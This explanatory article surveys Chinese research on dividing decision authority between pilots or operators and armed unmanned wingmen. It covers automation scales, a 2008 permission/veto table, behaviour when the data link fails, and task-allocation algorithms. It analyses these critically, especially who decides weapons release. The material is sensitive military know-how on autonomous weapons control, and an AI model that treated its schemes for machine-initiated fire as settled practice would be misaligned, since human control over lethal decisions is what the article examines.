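# Chinese research on shifting authority between pilots and unmanned wingmen

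## What authority means when a pilot leads drones

In manned-unmanned teaming, a crewed aircraft operates with one or more drones under its pilot's command. Most of these drones are unmanned wingmen, combat drones that fly with the crewed aircraft and take tasks from its pilot. Chinese aeronautical engineers have published on such teams since at least 2008. Part of their work concerns how to divide the team's many decisions, some of which must be made within seconds, between the pilot and the drones, and whether that division may change in flight.

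Authority here means the right to decide or carry out a function, such as choosing a route or firing a missile. Dynamic authority allocation means reassigning that right during a mission according to stated conditions. Human-factors researchers have long studied much the same idea in other settings as adaptive automation.

### Why some decisions have to move

Most drones today are controlled by people on the ground. In *Manned/unmanned aerial vehicle intelligent cooperation*, a review of artificial intelligence in this field, Lv, Ran and colleagues (2024) note that some drones still need two or more operators to handle the aircraft and its payload. They also argue that ground control copes badly with a fast-changing battle, and they regard moving the control station into a combat aircraft as inevitable. The pilot would then have to do the work of at least two operators for each such drone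 while also flying a fighter.

Lv and colleagues discuss voice commands, gesture recognition, gaze tracking and augmented-reality displays, which could help a pilot give orders or absorb information faster. But these tools don't reduce the number of orders he has to give. If each drone needs an instruction for every turn, several drones will overwhelm the pilot however fast he can talk. So the drone, or software in the cockpit, has to make some of the decisions for him.

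Another reason to let drones make some decisions is that the radio link can fail. Lv and colleagues list how a team should finish its mission without communications as one of the field's open problems, and a drone that isn't allowed to decide anything alone can do little in that situation.

People and drones also have different strengths, according to Lv and colleagues. Drones perceive a situation precisely and differ little from one another, but they interpret it poorly and adapt badly to new surroundings. People interpret and adapt well, but they are less precise, vary from one person to another and tire easily. Because people tire easily, a fixed division of labour may not be enough. A pilot who can comfortably supervise several drones on the way to the target may have no attention left for them once an enemy fighter appears.

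Control of a drone already passes from one group of people to another during an ordinary mission. Lv and colleagues describe a model of an air-to-air strike in which a command centre draws up the plan, a ground station works out the drone's mission beforehand, and the crewed aircraft takes control of the drones only when they have all reached the combat area. The point of this handover is fixed in advance. It is harder to transfer control between a human and a machine at a moment that nobody can fix before take-off.

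### Task, autonomy and authority

Papers on these teams often conflate three things. Task allocation means deciding which aircraft does which job. The level of autonomy is a step on a scale from full human control to independent action by the machine, and in practice many authors use it to grade what a drone can do alone. Authority is what the drone is allowed to do.

Suppose a pilot leads two drones against a ground radar. Assigning one drone to jam the radar and the other to attack it is task allocation. The attacking drone has high autonomy because it can plot its own route, find the radar and work out when to fire. Authority is a separate matter of whether that drone may fire on arrival or must wait for the pilot's consent. The consent rule and the drones' jobs can each be changed without changing the other.

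The literature on task allocation is little help on the question of consent. In *Manned/unmanned aerial vehicle cooperative combat system*, the broadest Chinese review of the subject, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) compare families of allocation algorithms. Centralised methods compute one plan for the whole team, while distributed methods let the aircraft divide the work among themselves, for instance by auction. The reviewers judge these methods by solution quality, speed, robustness and demands on computing power and data links, but not by whose approval a job needs.

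Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Key Technologies of the Cooperative Combat*, treat decision allocation, task allocation and formation control as separate parts of the team's main process. Separating decisions from tasks is useful because a team can reallocate its tasks every minute without ever moving a decision from human to machine.

Autonomy and authority are harder to distinguish. Lv and colleagues sort teams into three structures "by the degree of autonomy" of the drone. In the fully centralised structure, the drones support the crewed aircraft. In the partly distributed one, the crewed aircraft helps the drones to decide. In the structure without a centre, the drones can decide for themselves and are the crewed aircraft's equals. The paper sorts the structures by what the drones are able to do, but describes them by rank and by who has the right to decide. A commander could have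 drones capable of working in the third structure and still run them under the first.

The same review briefly covers dynamic authority allocation. In its general scheme for joint planning, one software layer handles communication with the pilot and another coordinates the drones as a group. A third layer connects to each drone's autonomous system and adaptively adjusts the "control permissions" of the two sides. Lv and colleagues describe this adjustment in a single clause and do not list the permissions or the conditions that change them, both of which a working scheme has to specify.

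### A ladder of human and machine roles

For the division itself, Chinese authors draw on a general scale from American human-factors research. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, asked which functions of a system designers should automate, and how far. Their scale has ten levels:

1. The human makes every decision and takes every action without help.
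2. The computer offers a full set of alternatives.
3. The computer narrows the set to a few.
4. The computer suggests one.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
6. The computer gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the human.
8. The computer acts and informs the human only if asked.
9. The computer acts and informs the human only if it decides to.
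10. The computer decides everything and acts, ignoring the human.

For weapons, the step from level five to level six matters most. At level five, a permission level, the machine proposes an action and waits for approval, while at level six, a veto level, it goes ahead unless the human objects in time. The two designs look nearly identical on a diagram, but if a pilot is busy evading a missile and misses the message, a drone at level five holds its fire and a drone at level six shoots. Chinese engineers have made their own selections from this range of roles. A control system from 2008, for example, has four authorization levels.

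The 2000 paper by Parasuraman and colleagues also gives a separate level of automation to each of four classes of function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. A drone may search for targets at level ten while it selects among them at level four. A description of a drone's autonomy therefore has to name the function, because no single level covers the whole system.

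The model also includes criteria for choosing a level. The main criteria are the operator's mental workload, situation awareness (how well the operator perceives, understands and anticipates what is happening), complacency and loss of skill. The secondary criteria are the reliability of the automation and the risk of a wrong decision or action. Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, and can create new coordination work. For example, a pilot with five drones at the permission level no longer steers them but has to read and answer a queue of requests.

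A known weakness of the ladder is that it has only one dimension, so more automation always means less human control. Many real arrangements do not fit, including one where better automation gives the human finer control. Still, the ladder offers a common measure for schemes described in different terms.

### The functions in an air engagement

A pilot and a drone can divide authority over the six functions of an air engagement: search, identification, target choice, manoeuvre, weapon release and guidance.

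Search means deciding where to look and with which sensor. A drone that does this alone and gets it wrong does little harm, although using an active radar can reveal the formation's position. Identification means deciding what a contact is, especially whether it is hostile. This is analysis rather than action, but its errors affect every later step. If the machine has labelled an airliner a bomber, a pilot who approves the attack has unknowingly approved an attack on an airliner.

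Target choice means deciding which hostile contact to attack and which aircraft will attack it. Choosing the contact commits the formation to an attack. Choosing the aircraft is task allocation, which software may well do better than a hurried pilot. Manoeuvre covers routes, positions in the formation and evasive turns. It is the most natural task to hand over because it requires constant small corrections.

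Release, the act of firing or dropping a weapon, falls into two classes of the 2000 model, because deciding to fire is selection and firing is implementation. A drone can open its weapon bay and launch a missile automatically after a pilot approves its launch request, in which case the decision is still entirely the pilot's. "The drone fires the missile" describes both this arrangement and one in which nobody asks the pilot. Any claim that a scheme automates weapons release therefore has to be checked for who decides to fire.

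Guidance means steering a missile in flight or supplying it with target data. One aircraft can guide a missile that another has fired, so a drone can take over guidance without also taking over release.

Xu, Pan and Wu (2018), in *Analysis on manned/unmanned aerial vehicle cooperative operation in antisubmarine warfare*, give a naval example of why weapons release needs its own rule. In their concept, a patrol aircraft with long-range sensors acts as the command aircraft, while stealthy drones, which can carry small submarine detectors and precision-guided weapons, cover a wide area of sea. The commander may therefore be in a different aircraft from the weapons. Calling the crewed aircraft the command aircraft establishes who gives the orders, but an order to patrol an area and attack submarines there can leave open whether the crew or the drone makes the final decision to release a weapon.

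### Five levels of coordination

Zhang and colleagues use a different scale, which grades the whole team. They describe five levels of coordination in four domains: physical, informational, cognitive and social. The table below takes the drone's abilities from the physical domain and the crewed aircraft's control from the informational domain. As the levels rise, the range of conditions widens in all four domains together. In the cognitive domain, this range applies to the quality of the team's picture of the battle and its combat intent. In the social domain, it applies to shared understanding and joint decisions.

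| Level | What the drone can do | What the crewed aircraft can do | Conditions the team can handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follow a fully structured control scheme | Exchange data with the drone through a ground station | A single environment |
| 2 | Cope with uncertainty; diagnose and isolate faults and reconfigure itself | Receive the drone's data directly | A local task environment |
| 3 | Make decisions and replan as the task and situation change | Control the drone's mission payload | Tasks in a few domains |
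| 4 | Interact and cooperate with other aircraft or systems | Control the drone's mission flight | Tasks in many domains |
| 5 | Learn by itself and organise itself within a swarm | Control the drone's launch and recovery | Any task environment |

At level five, the top of the scale, the crewed aircraft can launch and recover the drone. Someone else does this at lower levels. The Chinese word for launch, *fashe*, is also the ordinary word for firing a missile, but this entry does not refer to weapons authority. The verb's object is the unmanned platform, and the entry includes recovery, which does not apply to missiles. The column closely follows the levels of control in NATO's standard 4586 for drone control systems, and Zhang and colleagues cite a Chinese introduction to that standard.

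The two middle columns rise together. At level five, the drone is at its most independent and the crewed aircraft has its widest control over it. On the ten-level scale of 2000 this would be a contradiction, since more for the machine means less for the human. It makes sense if ability and authority are separate, because the drone can then do more by itself while the pilot can also control more of what it does. The table doesn't show how much of that control the pilot uses. It also doesn't show who may fire a weapon, so two teams at level five could have opposite rules on firing. Level three is control of the payload, which may be a camera or a bomb, but a pilot who can control a weapon may or may not be the only one allowed to release it.

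### Who publishes, and what their papers can show

Researchers at civilian universities, military academies and state companies often write these papers together. Lv and colleagues come from Beihang University in Beijing, the Zhongguancun Laboratory and an institute of the state electronics group CETC. *Operational Paradigm and Intelligent Decision-Making Architecture for Manned–Unmanned Cooperative Air Combat* (Lü, Ding and colleagues, 2026) lists authors from the Air Force Engineering University, the Beijing Institute of Technology, Beihang and a numbered unit of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The two lead authors, Lv Jinhu and Lü Maolong, share a surname that journals spell in two ways. Xu and colleagues teach or study at the Naval Aviation University and the Naval Command College. Other regular contributors are Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, the military's National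 University of Defense Technology, and institutes of the state aircraft maker AVIC.

A military address on a paper shows that someone inside the armed forces finds the problem worth studying, but it does not make the paper doctrine. Academies publish the work of doctoral students and lecturers, and much of the money comes from ordinary research funds. For example, a Shaanxi provincial natural-science programme funded the review by Zhang and colleagues.

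Most of the evidence also comes from simulation. In a typical study, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) designed a common type of joint strike based on the loyal-wingman concept and trained the aircraft by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error against a numerical reward. They then tested the resulting tactics on a digital simulation platform with a flight model that covers movement and rotation in all directions. A study like this can show that a method learns, that it performs well against the opponents and under the conditions the researchers programmed, and which decisions they thought a machine might take. It cannot show how a frightened pilot would use the system, whether the data link would survive jamming, or whether any air force has adopted the idea.

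Omissions need the same care. If the simulated drone fires without approval, the authors may favour that rule, or they may not have included a pilot in the simulation. Likewise, a box marked "pilot approves" in a diagram may reflect a regulation or only a convenient assumption. A reader cannot tell which unless the authors explain the choice.

Lv and colleagues, reviewing Chinese work on human-machine interaction, judge it to be at an early stage, with shallow theory and few applications. They find no complete theory of how pilot and drone reach a shared understanding of a situation, and very little research on unexpected events, which they call common in practice. Both gaps matter for authority, because consent means little if the pilot and drone understand the situation differently, and a prearranged division of authority is most likely to fail when something unexpected happens. Two years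 later, in July 2026, Lü and colleagues still described the research as fragmented. Their own demonstration ran in simulation, on what they call micro-task scenarios.

The flight tests described in this literature are mainly those of other countries. Zhang and colleagues list 19 test and evaluation projects from 1993 to 2023, all American, British or American-Australian. For Chinese practice, they cite reports from 2020 to 2023 in the PLA's newspaper and state media about drones and helicopters training together, including drones guiding helicopter strikes. These reports are better evidence of Chinese crews exercising with drones than any simulation is. But when a drone points out a target for a helicopter, the helicopter's crew still decides whether to fire, so such exercises reveal little about how a fighter pilot would share decisions with an armed wingman.

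## Task permission tables that change during a mission

One way to divide authority is to list a mission's tasks and set how much say the human has in each. In *The simulation of the human-machine partnership in UCAV operation*, Luan, Xue and Song (2008) designed a control system around such a list and let its entries change in flight. A UCAV, or unmanned combat air vehicle, is an armed drone. The three engineers, from Northwestern Polytechnical University, presented the system at an international aeronautics congress in Anchorage, Alaska.

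The human in this system is an operator who supervises several drones on screens at a mission planning and control station, not a fighter pilot. Luan and colleagues imagine a universal station that could be on the ground, at sea or in an aircraft, and they liken its software to the assistants that other engineers had designed for crewed cockpits. But the operator in their test had no aircraft to fly. Their work precedes the case of a pilot with wingmen, and it leaves out the pilot's main difficulty, flying his own aircraft while supervising the drones.

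### Why the division should vary

Luan and colleagues start from two rival designs. In one, the drone makes most of the decisions. In the other, a human commands it over a data link, so someone must build, maintain and protect the link, train the operators and accept the losses that human error causes. But human control brings knowledge and flexibility, and it satisfies international law and the rules of engagement, the orders that state when forces may fire. People have to answer for what they do, whereas the drone, in the paper's words, "hasn't proved its behaviors are acceptable and responsible".

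The three engineers expect the drone-centred design to win in the end, partly because controlling drones from a station in a very complex battle would take too much bandwidth. For the near future, they want a human in the loop for technical, cultural and legal reasons. A table of permissions suits both the near future and the long term because it allows tasks to be handed over one at a time as the drones improve.

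Much of this thinking came from abroad. In *The human-machine partnership in UCAV operations*, a paper from the British defence company QinetiQ, White (2001) had already called for a command interface with variable autonomy and discussed its implications for authorising weapons release. Luan and colleagues echo White's title and borrow four conditions for good coordination. The human, the station and the drone must each know their role and level of authority, share the same goals, have the right information and be able to communicate.

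They also cite American research on delegation. Miller's *Delegation Architectures* argues that as fewer people control more vehicles, they should hand tasks over, for example by giving the vehicle a goal, instead of steering it through every step. At their own university, Zhang, Song and Hou worked in 2005 on reallocating functions and matching workload to the operator, in *Cognitive-engineering-based study on key technology of UCAV system*. They found no mature theory of how people and combat drones should interact. Song Bifeng is an author of both papers from the university.

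### Four levels of authorization

Each task in the table has one of four levels.

| Level | Who proposes the plan | What the operator does | What happens if he does not respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | The operator | Controls the proposal and its execution | Nothing |
| Permission | The drone system | Accepts or rejects the plan | The drone does not carry out the plan |
| Veto | The drone system | Accepts or rejects the plan within a time limit | The drone carries out the plan when the time runs out |
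| Autonomous | The drone system | Nothing | The drone carries out the plan without asking |

Luan and colleagues took these levels from American work on drones such as the experimental X-45. Permission and veto match levels five and six of the ten-level scale from 2000. The autonomous level covers levels seven to ten, which include both machines that always report what they have done and machines that never do, so an operator could not tell from the label whether to expect a report.

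### The task manager and the shift protocol

The paper describes software called the task manager, which controls the table. It assigns each task and changes how the task is carried out when the situation changes, such as when communications break or a new event occurs that the drone cannot handle. It also assesses threats and the condition of the equipment. The operator can reassign tasks through a screen at the station, within the limits of the protocol.

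He sends each drone a mission list rather than steering it in normal flight. The list is a rough plan made up of points where the drone has to navigate, use a sensor or communicate, and the drone works out the details. The list comes with separate plans for flight, sensors and weapons, and another that sets out the task authorizations and how they shift. The drone therefore carries its permissions on board, which matters when the station can no longer reach it.

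The "task authorization and shift protocol" is a large set of rules that settles conflicts between functions or commands. A direct command from the operator has the highest priority, because he sends it in an emergency, when the drone has to act at once. Plans from the station come next and override the drone's own. Luan and colleagues explain that the station has a more detailed picture because it combines the drone's data with information from satellites and from bases on land and at sea. The drone's own plans are mostly quick reactions, such as a manoeuvre to avoid a threat.

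Priority is separate from permission. A drone may have full authority to choose its route, but a direct command can still override its choice while the link works.

For example, suppose that before take-off the operator sets "permission" as the level for planning a route around a newly discovered radar. On the way to the target, the drone detects an unmapped radar, works out a detour, sends it to the station and waits for approval. The operator sees from satellite data that the detour crosses a missile site, so he rejects it and sends a better route.

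Later the link fails. Because the drone can no longer get an answer, the task shifts to the autonomous level under the drone's onboard rules. When the drone meets the next radar, it plans a detour and flies it without waiting for approval. Once the link is restored, the drone again sends its plans and waits for approval, so the task has in effect returned to the permission level.

Luan and colleagues describe the upward shift more fully than the return. They do not explain what should happen to a manoeuvre the drone has already begun on its own, or how the operator catches up on decisions he missed.

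A changing table also requires the operator to keep track of which mode each task is in. If he thinks a task is at permission when it has moved to veto, he will expect the drone to wait for his approval, but it will go ahead unless he objects. Luan and colleagues want the station to keep him aware of the current mode. They acknowledge that the arrangement is a compromise between flexibility and certainty.

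### "Manual and rarely veto"

Luan and colleagues consider the veto level well suited to people working with drones. An operator with several drones needs to respond only when he disagrees. But they add that veto carries risks, so the protocol has to name the tasks that may use it. Their example is weapon authorization, for which the level is "manual and rarely veto".

At the manual level, the drone fires a missile only if the operator decides it should. At the veto level, it fires unless the operator objects, so the attack goes ahead whether the operator agrees with it, is busy with another drone or has a frozen screen.

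The protection a veto offers depends on the time limit, which the paper does not specify. Thirty seconds might be enough to check one target, but would be much less useful if three drones sent requests together.

Luan and colleagues also leave "rarely" undefined. They do not say who may set weapons to the veto level, in which situations, or whether the task manager may do so during the flight. Under their general rule, the operator sets the level of every task before the mission, and the level then changes with the situation. Read strictly, this would let a weapon move from manual to veto in the air. A more cautious reading is that a commander might choose veto before take-off for a few special cases. Under either reading, the decision to fire can pass to the machine in exceptional cases.

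The phrase also omits the permission level, at which the drone would propose an attack and wait for approval. Yet elsewhere in the paper, the drone sends attack plans to the station and waits for the operator's response. The two passages are consistent if planning an attack and authorising the weapon are separate tasks in the table. The drone may then propose the attack, while authorising the weapon remains manual.

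### When the data link breaks

While the link works, the drone sends the station its target data, its own condition and its plans, and waits for a reply. If the link is damaged, it collects information, assesses the situation, plans and acts by itself. Luan and colleagues write that the levels of "some" task authorizations then rise. They do not say which tasks, or whether any involve weapons.

The omission matters because the two weapon settings have opposite effects without a link. If weapons stay at manual, the drone cannot fire because nobody can give the order. If they are at veto, the drone fires when the time runs out, because either its request never reaches the operator or his objection never reaches the drone. The paper contains no rule that cancels the request, so without a link veto amounts to autonomy, even if nobody raises the level.

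The weapons question is harder to settle because, in the test mission, the drone "executes the plan automatically" when the link is interrupted. This may refer only to the flight plan, but a mission list can include a weapon plan, and drones sent to destroy a radar have an attack in their plan from the start. If the operator approved that attack before take-off, the drone would be carrying out a human decision, though one based on old information. If the operator approved only the route, the drone would be making the decision to fire.

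There is a military case for raising the weapons level along with the others, because if drones hold their fire whenever the link fails, a defender can keep them from firing by jamming it. But a drone cut off from the station also loses the station's better picture of the situation, which is the paper's reason for letting the station overrule it. The drone would then be making its most serious decision, whether to fire, with its poorest information.

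### The test with three drones

Luan and colleagues tested the scheme in a simulator, with one operator in charge of three drones. The mission was to suppress enemy air defences, which means destroying or disabling the radars and missiles that threaten other aircraft. The drones took off from one base with two guided missiles each and attacked an island's defences alongside crewed aircraft. The defenders had a fire direction centre, three radars and eight surface-to-air missile installations. The centre and the radars were the primary targets, so the team had six missiles for four targets. It also had to avoid detection and attack.

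With help from subject experts, the researchers broke the mission down from its overall goal to the smallest actions and assigned authorization levels to the subtasks. The drones handled communications and flight control. The operator and the drones shared monitoring, target detection and identification, planning and tactical decisions. Weapon authorization belonged to the operator and his commander under the rules of engagement. The full system was designed for a commander over three operators, but the study focused on a single operator, who used separate displays for information, drone status and drone tasks.

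The researchers compared the flexible arrangement with one that had high levels of autonomy and one that had as much manual control as possible. They report that task times and performance differed across the three, and that participants rated the flexible arrangement highest. From this they conclude that it is better than both alternatives, though they call the evidence preliminary.

That evidence is thin. The abstract mentions "several operators" and the discussion mentions "many test pilots", but the paper does not give the number of participants. Higher ratings show that these people preferred the flexible arrangement, but people can prefer a system that does not help them make better decisions. Luan and colleagues also describe the simulation as rough and say that the task management needs more detail.

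The choice of alternatives is a bigger problem. Both were close to an extreme, and the flexible arrangement differed from both by mixing levels across tasks and letting those levels change during the mission. A fairer alternative would have been a sensible mixture that stayed fixed throughout. Without it, nobody can tell whether the operators liked the changes in flight or just liked having the drone do some tasks and not others.

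### What changed in later Chinese work

The 2008 paper seems to have had little direct influence. The university's record of it shows two citations in Scopus, a database of academic literature. But the idea of changing permissions in flight came up again at the same university four years later.

*Management of UCAV's autonomous control level based on process* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2012) divides control authority into levels and presents a mathematical model that adjusts the level as the battle moves from one stage to the next and the drone's condition changes. The researchers, who worked at Northwestern Polytechnical and the Chengdu Aircraft Design and Research Institute, report that in simulation the method made good use of the drone's autonomy and reduced the work of the people on the ground.

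In the 2008 scheme, the operator fills in the table beforehand, and the clearest trigger for a change is losing the link. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues instead calculate the level and tie it to the stage of combat. This is appealing because a drone on its way to the target and a drone under attack need different amounts of freedom. It also means that whoever writes the formula makes part of the decision that Luan and colleagues had left to the operator. The human is still on the ground in this version, and the abstract does not mention weapons.

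The paper's Chinese title refers to *kongzhi quanxian*, or control authority, while its English title refers to "autonomous control level", which shows how easily authority and autonomy are confused.

Several later schemes no longer assign levels to individual tasks. Chen, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Human/unmanned-aerial-vehicle team collaborative decision-making with limited intervention*, base the levels on the leader's interventions, to reduce his workload. Huo and Duan (2026), in *Game-Based Human-Swarm Shared Formation Control Authority Transfer of Manned-Unmanned Aerial Team*, define five levels of autonomy for the formation and use game theory to move control between the pilot and the drones. The 2024 review by Zhang and colleagues grades the team as a whole on five levels. A single level is easier for a busy pilot to remember than a table, but a rule such as "free to manoeuvre,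 not free to fire" has to be added separately.

The triggers, meanwhile, have become much more precise. The Chinese Institute of Command and Control, a professional society, publishes voluntary standards for unmanned systems on land, on water and in the air. The part on autonomous planning, CICC's *Collaborative awareness, decision-making, and control for unmanned systems* (2025), lists six kinds of event that can make a system replan:

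- a predicted collision that is closer in time than the system needs to stop safely
- a lasting departure from the planned path
- too little energy for the task, or the failure of a key component
- delays or data losses on the link above a threshold
- a change of task from a higher decision level or a human
- a situation that no longer fits the assumptions behind the plan

When an event crosses only a local threshold, the units it affects replan, and when it crosses a global threshold, the whole group does. Units that have lost communications must agree on a decision among themselves within a set number of rounds. If they find no workable plan in time, the affected units automatically stop, return or destroy themselves, depending on the type and severity of the problem. Luan and colleagues had said only that some levels rise in such cases.

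The human's role also differs. In the 2008 scheme, he decides in advance which plans need his approval. Under the standard, replanning runs automatically, but the system must keep a channel through which a person can take over, remotely or on the spot. When someone does, automatic replanning pauses and the system confirms the transfer of control. This is closer to the autonomous level with an override than to permission or veto.

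The standard covers events that change plans, but it contains no table of permissions. It also has no rule on weapons release, although it tells designers to score a target's value, how soon the target might escape and its influence in the opposing side's network. It mentions weapons once, in a list with cameras and radars, as equipment whose functions and limits the planning software must account for.

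## Dividing tasks and decisions between pilot and drones

In the 2008 scheme, the operator sends each drone a mission list. When several aircraft share dozens of targets, someone must first work out which aircraft gets which tasks. Chinese engineers usually treat this as an optimisation problem. They describe the aircraft and tasks in numbers, define what makes a plan good and use software to search for the best one. Fewer papers address how to divide decisions between people and machines, which is closer to the question of authority.

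### Task allocation as an optimisation problem

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent collaborative task pre-allocation based on improved sand cat swarm optimization algorithm*, plan reconnaissance and attack tasks for a team of crewed and unmanned aircraft before take-off. Their model uses each task's location, value, type, minimum number of aircraft and any required order relative to other tasks. For each aircraft, it uses the position, value, maximum number of tasks of each type, and probabilities of detecting each target, destroying it and surviving the task.

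The software then chooses a value for each pair of aircraft and task. The variable X<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if aircraft i carries out task j, and 0 if it doesn't. A good plan has a high expected gain, a low threat to the aircraft and a short total distance. These three quantities have different units, so Zhou and colleagues scale them to make them comparable and combine them into one score. In outline:

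score = w<sub>1</sub> × gain − w<sub>2</sub> × threat − w<sub>3</sub> × distance

The commander sets the three weights, which add up to one. The paper's software minimises an objective function with the same three parts.

The constraints rule out plans that no team could fly. An aircraft cannot take more tasks than it can carry out, and each task must get enough aircraft. Every aircraft must suit the type of task, do one task at a time, and have enough fuel to return. The output is an ordered list of tasks for each aircraft.

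Zhou and colleagues write each plan as a row of numbers, one per task. The whole-number part identifies the aircraft, and the decimal part determines the order of its tasks. In their illustration, task 2 has the value 1.3 and task 5 has the value 1.5, so aircraft 1 does task 2 and then task 5. The software starts with 50 rows and changes them repeatedly, making large changes at first and small ones later. It also removes groups of related tasks from a plan and puts each task back where it adds the least distance. This helps it move on from a plan that is better than all similar plans but isn't the best overall.

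The researchers first tried the method on a standard delivery problem, in which vehicles have to reach customers within set times. Over 30 runs, its best route was 230.8 km long, compared with 233.3, 233.8 and 247.8 km for the three rival algorithms. That route was only about one per cent shorter than the next best, but the new method reached its answer after about 16 rounds on average, while the others needed between 52 and 95.

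Zhou and colleagues then tested their method on a combat scenario with eight aircraft and 25 ground tasks. Even ignoring task order, there are nearly 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> ways to assign each task to one aircraft. With weights of 0.3 for gain, 0.4 for threat and 0.3 for distance, the search settled after about 110 rounds on a plan that gave each aircraft two to four tasks. The researchers compared the rival algorithms only on the delivery problem, so the combat test shows that their method finds a workable plan, but not that it finds a better plan than the rivals would.

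The model doesn't record whether an aircraft has a pilot on board. A planner could give the crewed aircraft a higher value, so that risking it would count more heavily against a plan, but the software would otherwise treat it like a drone. The model also leaves out the pilot's workload, so a plan could have him attacking a target himself just when three drones need his attention.

Other models differ mainly in how they describe the tasks. *Formation and adjustment of manned/unmanned combat aerial vehicle cooperative engagement system* (Zhong, Yao and colleagues, 2018) measures task needs and drone capabilities in eight kinds of resource. Its scenario has 20 combat drones at four starting points and 18 task locations. One task needs 5 of the first resource, 2 of the second, 6 of the third and 1 of the eighth. No single drone the paper lists can supply all of that. If capabilities simply add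 up, two can do it together, because one has 8 of the second resource and 6 of the third, and the other has 9 of the first and 1 of the eighth. Allocation then means forming small teams as well as assigning tasks.

In *Cooperative task assignment algorithm of manned/unmanned aerial vehicle in uncertain environment*, Li, Wang and colleagues deal with poor intelligence by using ranges instead of single values. A planner who doesn't know the exact threat from a missile site can enter a lowest and a highest figure. The range reflects what the planner knows more accurately than a single value would, though someone still has to supply it.

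### Aircraft that bid for tasks

Zhou and colleagues use a central solver, which runs on one computer. When the aircraft divide the work among themselves, the most common method is the contract net. One aircraft announces a task, the software on each of the others calculates how well that aircraft could do it and sends a bid, and the announcing aircraft awards the task to the best bidder.

Liu and Zhang (2010), of Northwestern Polytechnical University, built such a system for a mixed formation in *Cooperative task assignment method of manned/unmanned aerial vehicle formation*. They added a priority for each task and used the same bidding process before and during the mission. They found that it worked well in both phases in a simulated combat scenario.

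An auction also relies on bids, but it can run for several rounds, with aircraft revising their bids until the assignments stop changing. This takes time, particularly if every aircraft must plan for every possible combination of tasks. Wan, Yao and Sun (2013), in *Distributed task allocation method of manned/unmanned combat Agents*, reduced the work by letting aircraft bid as groups and processing candidate plans in advance. In simulation at the Air Force Engineering University, their method came close to the ideal allocation within a limited number of rounds.

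A year later, Wan, Yao and colleagues (2014), in *Distributed cooperative target assignment method of manned combat agents*, studied a force of several groups in which crewed aircraft control combat drones. They extended the contract net's rules for selecting targets, announcing them, bidding and choosing the winner. The procedure assigns a target both to a drone and to the crewed aircraft that controls it. In simulation, it produced good plans with few messages but took slightly more computing time, a useful trade if an enemy is jamming the radio links.

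The strengths and weaknesses in the table below follow the 2024 review by Zhang and colleagues.

| Method | Who works out the plan | Main strengths | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central, exact | One computer | High-quality plan for the whole team | Copes badly with large problems and chance events |
| Central, approximate | One computer | Simple and easy to build | Results vary between runs; hard to extend |
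| Contract net or auction | The aircraft, through bids | Fast, flexible and robust | Weaker plan for the team as a whole; drones lack computing power |
| Hybrid | Both | Combines the strengths of central planning and bidding | Hard to design; needs capable drones and reliable data links |

The method of Zhou and colleagues belongs in the second row, as does the one in *Cooperative Task Allocation Method of MCAV/UCAV Formation* (Zhong, Yao and colleagues, 2016). The latter imitates the way ants find routes. It picks a drone at random, lists the tasks the drone could take without breaking a constraint, and chooses the next task by its effect on the overall score. Zhong and colleagues report that it was fast and stable in simulation. However, each research group built its own combat scenario, so their results can't show which method is best.

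### When an aircraft is lost or a task appears

If a drone is shot down on its way to jam a radar, a central solver has to remove it from the inputs, update the positions of the other aircraft and run again. Zhou and colleagues' model supports part of this, since it can mark tasks as no longer valid and update the distances between points. But they designed their method for use before take-off, when there is plenty of time to compute, and did not test it on a loss in flight.

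Rerunning the solver may also change more of the plan than necessary. The best plan for seven aircraft can differ from the best plan for eight in every list, and the pilot would then have to learn a new plan in the middle of a battle. If the solver runs on the aircraft that was shot down, the team also loses its planner.

With a contract net, the team only has to announce the jamming task again. The remaining drones bid for it, one wins, and the others carry on as before. A newly discovered target goes through the same steps, and a priority like the one in Liu and Zhang's model can put it ahead of routine jobs. But a series of sensible changes can add up to a poor plan. For example, the nearest drone might take the jamming task and then be too far away for an attack that only it could have carried out.

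Some researchers try to limit this problem by letting aircraft exchange tasks afterwards. *Autonomous Teaming and Task Collaboration for Multi-Agent Systems in Dynamic Environments* describes a contract net for forces that may lose units. The units first form groups. The groups then bid for tasks, the units within each group bid in turn, and a final stage reallocates and swaps tasks to improve the result.

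Hybrid methods keep a central planner for part of the force. Tang, Qin and Xin (2010) divided a group of drones, with no crewed aircraft, into clusters. Each cluster allocated its own targets centrally, and an auction between the clusters allocated any targets left over. In their simulations, this spread the work more evenly than traditional methods did. A mixed force could use the same structure, with one crewed aircraft planning for each cluster.

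The table of drone capabilities in the 2018 paper by Zhong and colleagues lists only one kind of drone with any of the eighth resource. If the team loses every drone of that kind, it must drop the tasks that need this resource, because software cannot replace a lost capability.

In a review of task allocation for drone swarms, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) still list reallocating tasks after a sudden event, when there is little time to compute, as an open problem. Wang, Wen and colleagues also studied allocation during the mission in *Dynamic task allocation for heterogeneous manned-unmanned aerial vehicle teamwork* (2018).

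### From tasks to decisions

Once a drone has been assigned to attack a radar, the pilot or the drone must still choose the route, confirm the target and decide whether to fire. Decision allocation determines which of them makes each choice. Zhong, Yao and Sun (2016) studied this for a crewed aircraft and combat drones in *Decision-making allocation method in manned/unmanned combat aerial vehicle cooperative engagement*. Hu, Yang and Zhang (2015), in *The design and analysis of hierarchical decision-making for manned/unmanned cooperative engagement*, proposed a hierarchy that covers the decisions of both the pilots and the drone, and tried it in three simulated cases.

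Liu, Chen and Kong work at a laboratory for electro-optic control in Luoyang. Their paper, *Decision allocation of C2 system based on ULMADM*, describes a step-by-step method for allocating decisions in the command system of a mixed formation. They first list every decision the system has to make. They then assign some outright, either because a human or a machine is obviously better at them or because policy or regulations restrict them. They use the calculation only for the remaining decisions.

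For those, experts judge how much eight human strengths and eight machine strengths would contribute. The human strengths include creativity and learning from experience, and the machine strengths include fast calculation and working without a break. The experts answer in words such as "a little large" and can give a range when they are unsure. The method converts the words into numbers from −5 to 5 and calculates a weighted average for the human and another for the machine.

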